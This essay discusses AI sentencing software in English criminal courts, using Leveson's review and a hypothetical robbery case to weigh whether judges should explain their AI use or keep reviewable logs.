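Legal Cheek reports that the second part of Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts in England and Wales, published in February 2026, warns against "predictive" tools, which analyse data to forecast future outcomes. Leveson considers the potential for bias too great and says such systems should not replace human judgment. He supports AI for other purposes, including translation, transcription, summarising case files and helping prosecutors find gaps in their evidence. He says these uses should "augment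 rather than replace" human decision-making.

A risk score is clearly predictive in this sense. The 30-month suggestion is harder to classify because it estimates what a judge would usually decide rather than what the robber will do. But Leveson's concern about bias applies to both.

It is also hard to say whether a suggested sentence augments or replaces a judge's decision. If software suggests 30 months, the judge still passes the sentence, so the supplier can always say that its software only augments her decision. A summary of the case file, which Leveson would allow, could also affect the sentence. If the summary omits the robber's disabled sister and the judge relies on it, she may never consider his strongest mitigation.

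### Pragmatic and technical reasons

A more ambitious proposal would widen a judge's duty to give reasons when she uses AI. Besides the ordinary reasons for the sentence, she would have to give pragmatic reasons, which describe how she used the system, and technical reasons, which describe how it works.

In her pragmatic reasons, the judge would identify the system and its version, say whether it was proprietary, and mention any known errors or biases. She would explain why she used it and at what stage, for example while establishing the facts, reaching the decision or writing it up. She would also say whether it changed her initial view, how she checked its output, and whether she had any training in using it. If she used a language model, she would disclose her prompts.

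In the robbery case, a judge in England who had seen the formula might say:

> I used the court's sentencing software, version 3, which a private company owns. Before I opened it, I had heard both lawyers and written down a provisional sentence of 24 months. The software suggested 30. I checked your record and found that it had counted your convictions correctly. I have kept to 24 months because the software takes only six months off for your guilty plea, and the guideline entitles you to twelve.

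The technical reasons would always include a general account of the system and, where necessary, an explanation of the particular output. They could also cover the main design choices and who is responsible for the system:

> The software estimates the sentence from what courts have given in past robbery cases. Its estimate is based only on previous convictions, whether the robber showed a weapon, and whether he pleaded guilty. It does not account for your remorse or your sister's dependence on you. For the same robbery by a man with no convictions, the estimate would have been 16 months.

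Neither statement would justify 24 months. The first includes one good reason, about the plea, and the second includes none. But the robber can tell from the second that the judge could not have learned about his sister from the software, so he knows to listen for whether the judge herself considered his sister.

The proposal would require judges to disclose only the AI system's influence on their decisions. A judge would not have to mention that she was swayed by a defendant's smirk or his resemblance to her brother. Critics could call this another double standard. A partial answer is that the court chose to introduce the software and can record when a judge opens it, but nobody can record how she reacts to a smirk.

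### Objections to the wider duty

Judges are not usually trained in technology, and many could not write the technical reasons. The EU's AI Act will do little to change this. It originally required deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. As amended, it requires them only to support the development of that literacy, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

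A specialist office could write the general account once for every judge to use, since it would be the same for every robber. But a judge might be unable to defend that account if a lawyer questioned it. She could probably learn enough about the robbery formula in an afternoon to defend it, but neither she nor the specialists could say much about why a language model proposed 30 months.

In such cases, the technical reasons would have to come from post-hoc methods, which only approximate what the model did. If the judge read out such an explanation in court, the robber would probably take it as exact. Telling him that nobody knows how the system reached its figure would be more useful, because his lawyer could then ask why the court had consulted it.

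More explanation can also make a judgment harder to understand. People given too much information may miss the important parts or stop reading, and a defendant who has just heard several minutes about training data may not notice that the judge accepted his remorse. Preparing the explanations would use up some of the time the software saved the judge, and she might be tempted to use a chatbot without mentioning it.

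The wider duty could also produce more appeals. In Brazil and Mexico, where judges already have a more demanding duty to give reasons, parties often appeal over the reasoning alone. The eighteenth-century English judge Lord Mansfield is said to have advised against giving reasons, because the judgment would probably be right and the reasons certainly wrong. A judge might likewise pass a sound sentence but describe the software incorrectly. An appeal court could deal with this by asking whether the mistake affected the sentence.

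The duty to explain may also fall on the wrong person. If the judge has to explain why the formula takes only six months off for a guilty plea, the company that designed the formula may never have to.

These objections are much stronger against technical reasons than against pragmatic ones. A judge does not need to understand a model to say that she opened it after writing down a sentence of 24 months. But she might misremember which came first, or find it convenient to say that the software never changed her mind, so the reliability of a pragmatic reason depends on the evidence for it.

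### Records instead of explanations

Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues suggested in 2021 that organisations make automated decisions reviewable instead of relying on explanations of the model. They argue that the complexity of these systems limits how much an explanation can help, sometimes even for experts, and that most people care less about how a model works than about its purpose, who is responsible for it and how it affects people.

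Reviewability means keeping thorough records of the whole process, from commissioning and designing a system to using it and dealing with the consequences. For the court's software, the records would show who ordered it, which past sentences the developers used, what tests they ran and when they changed the weights. In each case, they would also show what the clerk entered and what the judge did. The log for the robbery might read:

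| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.15 | Clerk enters three previous convictions, a weapon and a guilty plea |
| 11.40 | Judge records a provisional sentence of 24 months, with reasons |
| 11.42 | Judge opens the suggestion, which is 37 months |
| 11.55 | Judge passes a sentence of 27 months |

The robber's lawyer could find two problems here without knowing anything about the formula. The clerk had entered one conviction too many, and the judge had added three months after seeing a figure based on that mistake. The log would not prove that the figure caused the increase, since the judge might have reread the guideline in those thirteen minutes. But it would give the lawyer good grounds to ask her whether it did, and an appeal court could compare her answer with the reasons she wrote at 11.40.

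The court could also compare the logs of several thousand cases, much as researchers compared sentences in Virginia. It might find that judges moved towards high suggestions more often than towards low ones, or that their departures from the software's suggestions were less favourable to foreign defendants.

Records also have drawbacks. Some judges would object to keeping a record of provisional views they later abandoned, because lawyers would quote them on appeal. A judge who wanted to get around the requirement could write the same vague provisional reasons each time. The defence could use a log only if they had access to it and time to study it, so the court would have to provide it before the appeal deadline.

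A reviewable record also does not change the judge's ordinary duty to explain the sentence. The log could show that she had considered 24 months, seen 37 and imposed 27, but she would still have to tell the robber why 27 months was right.
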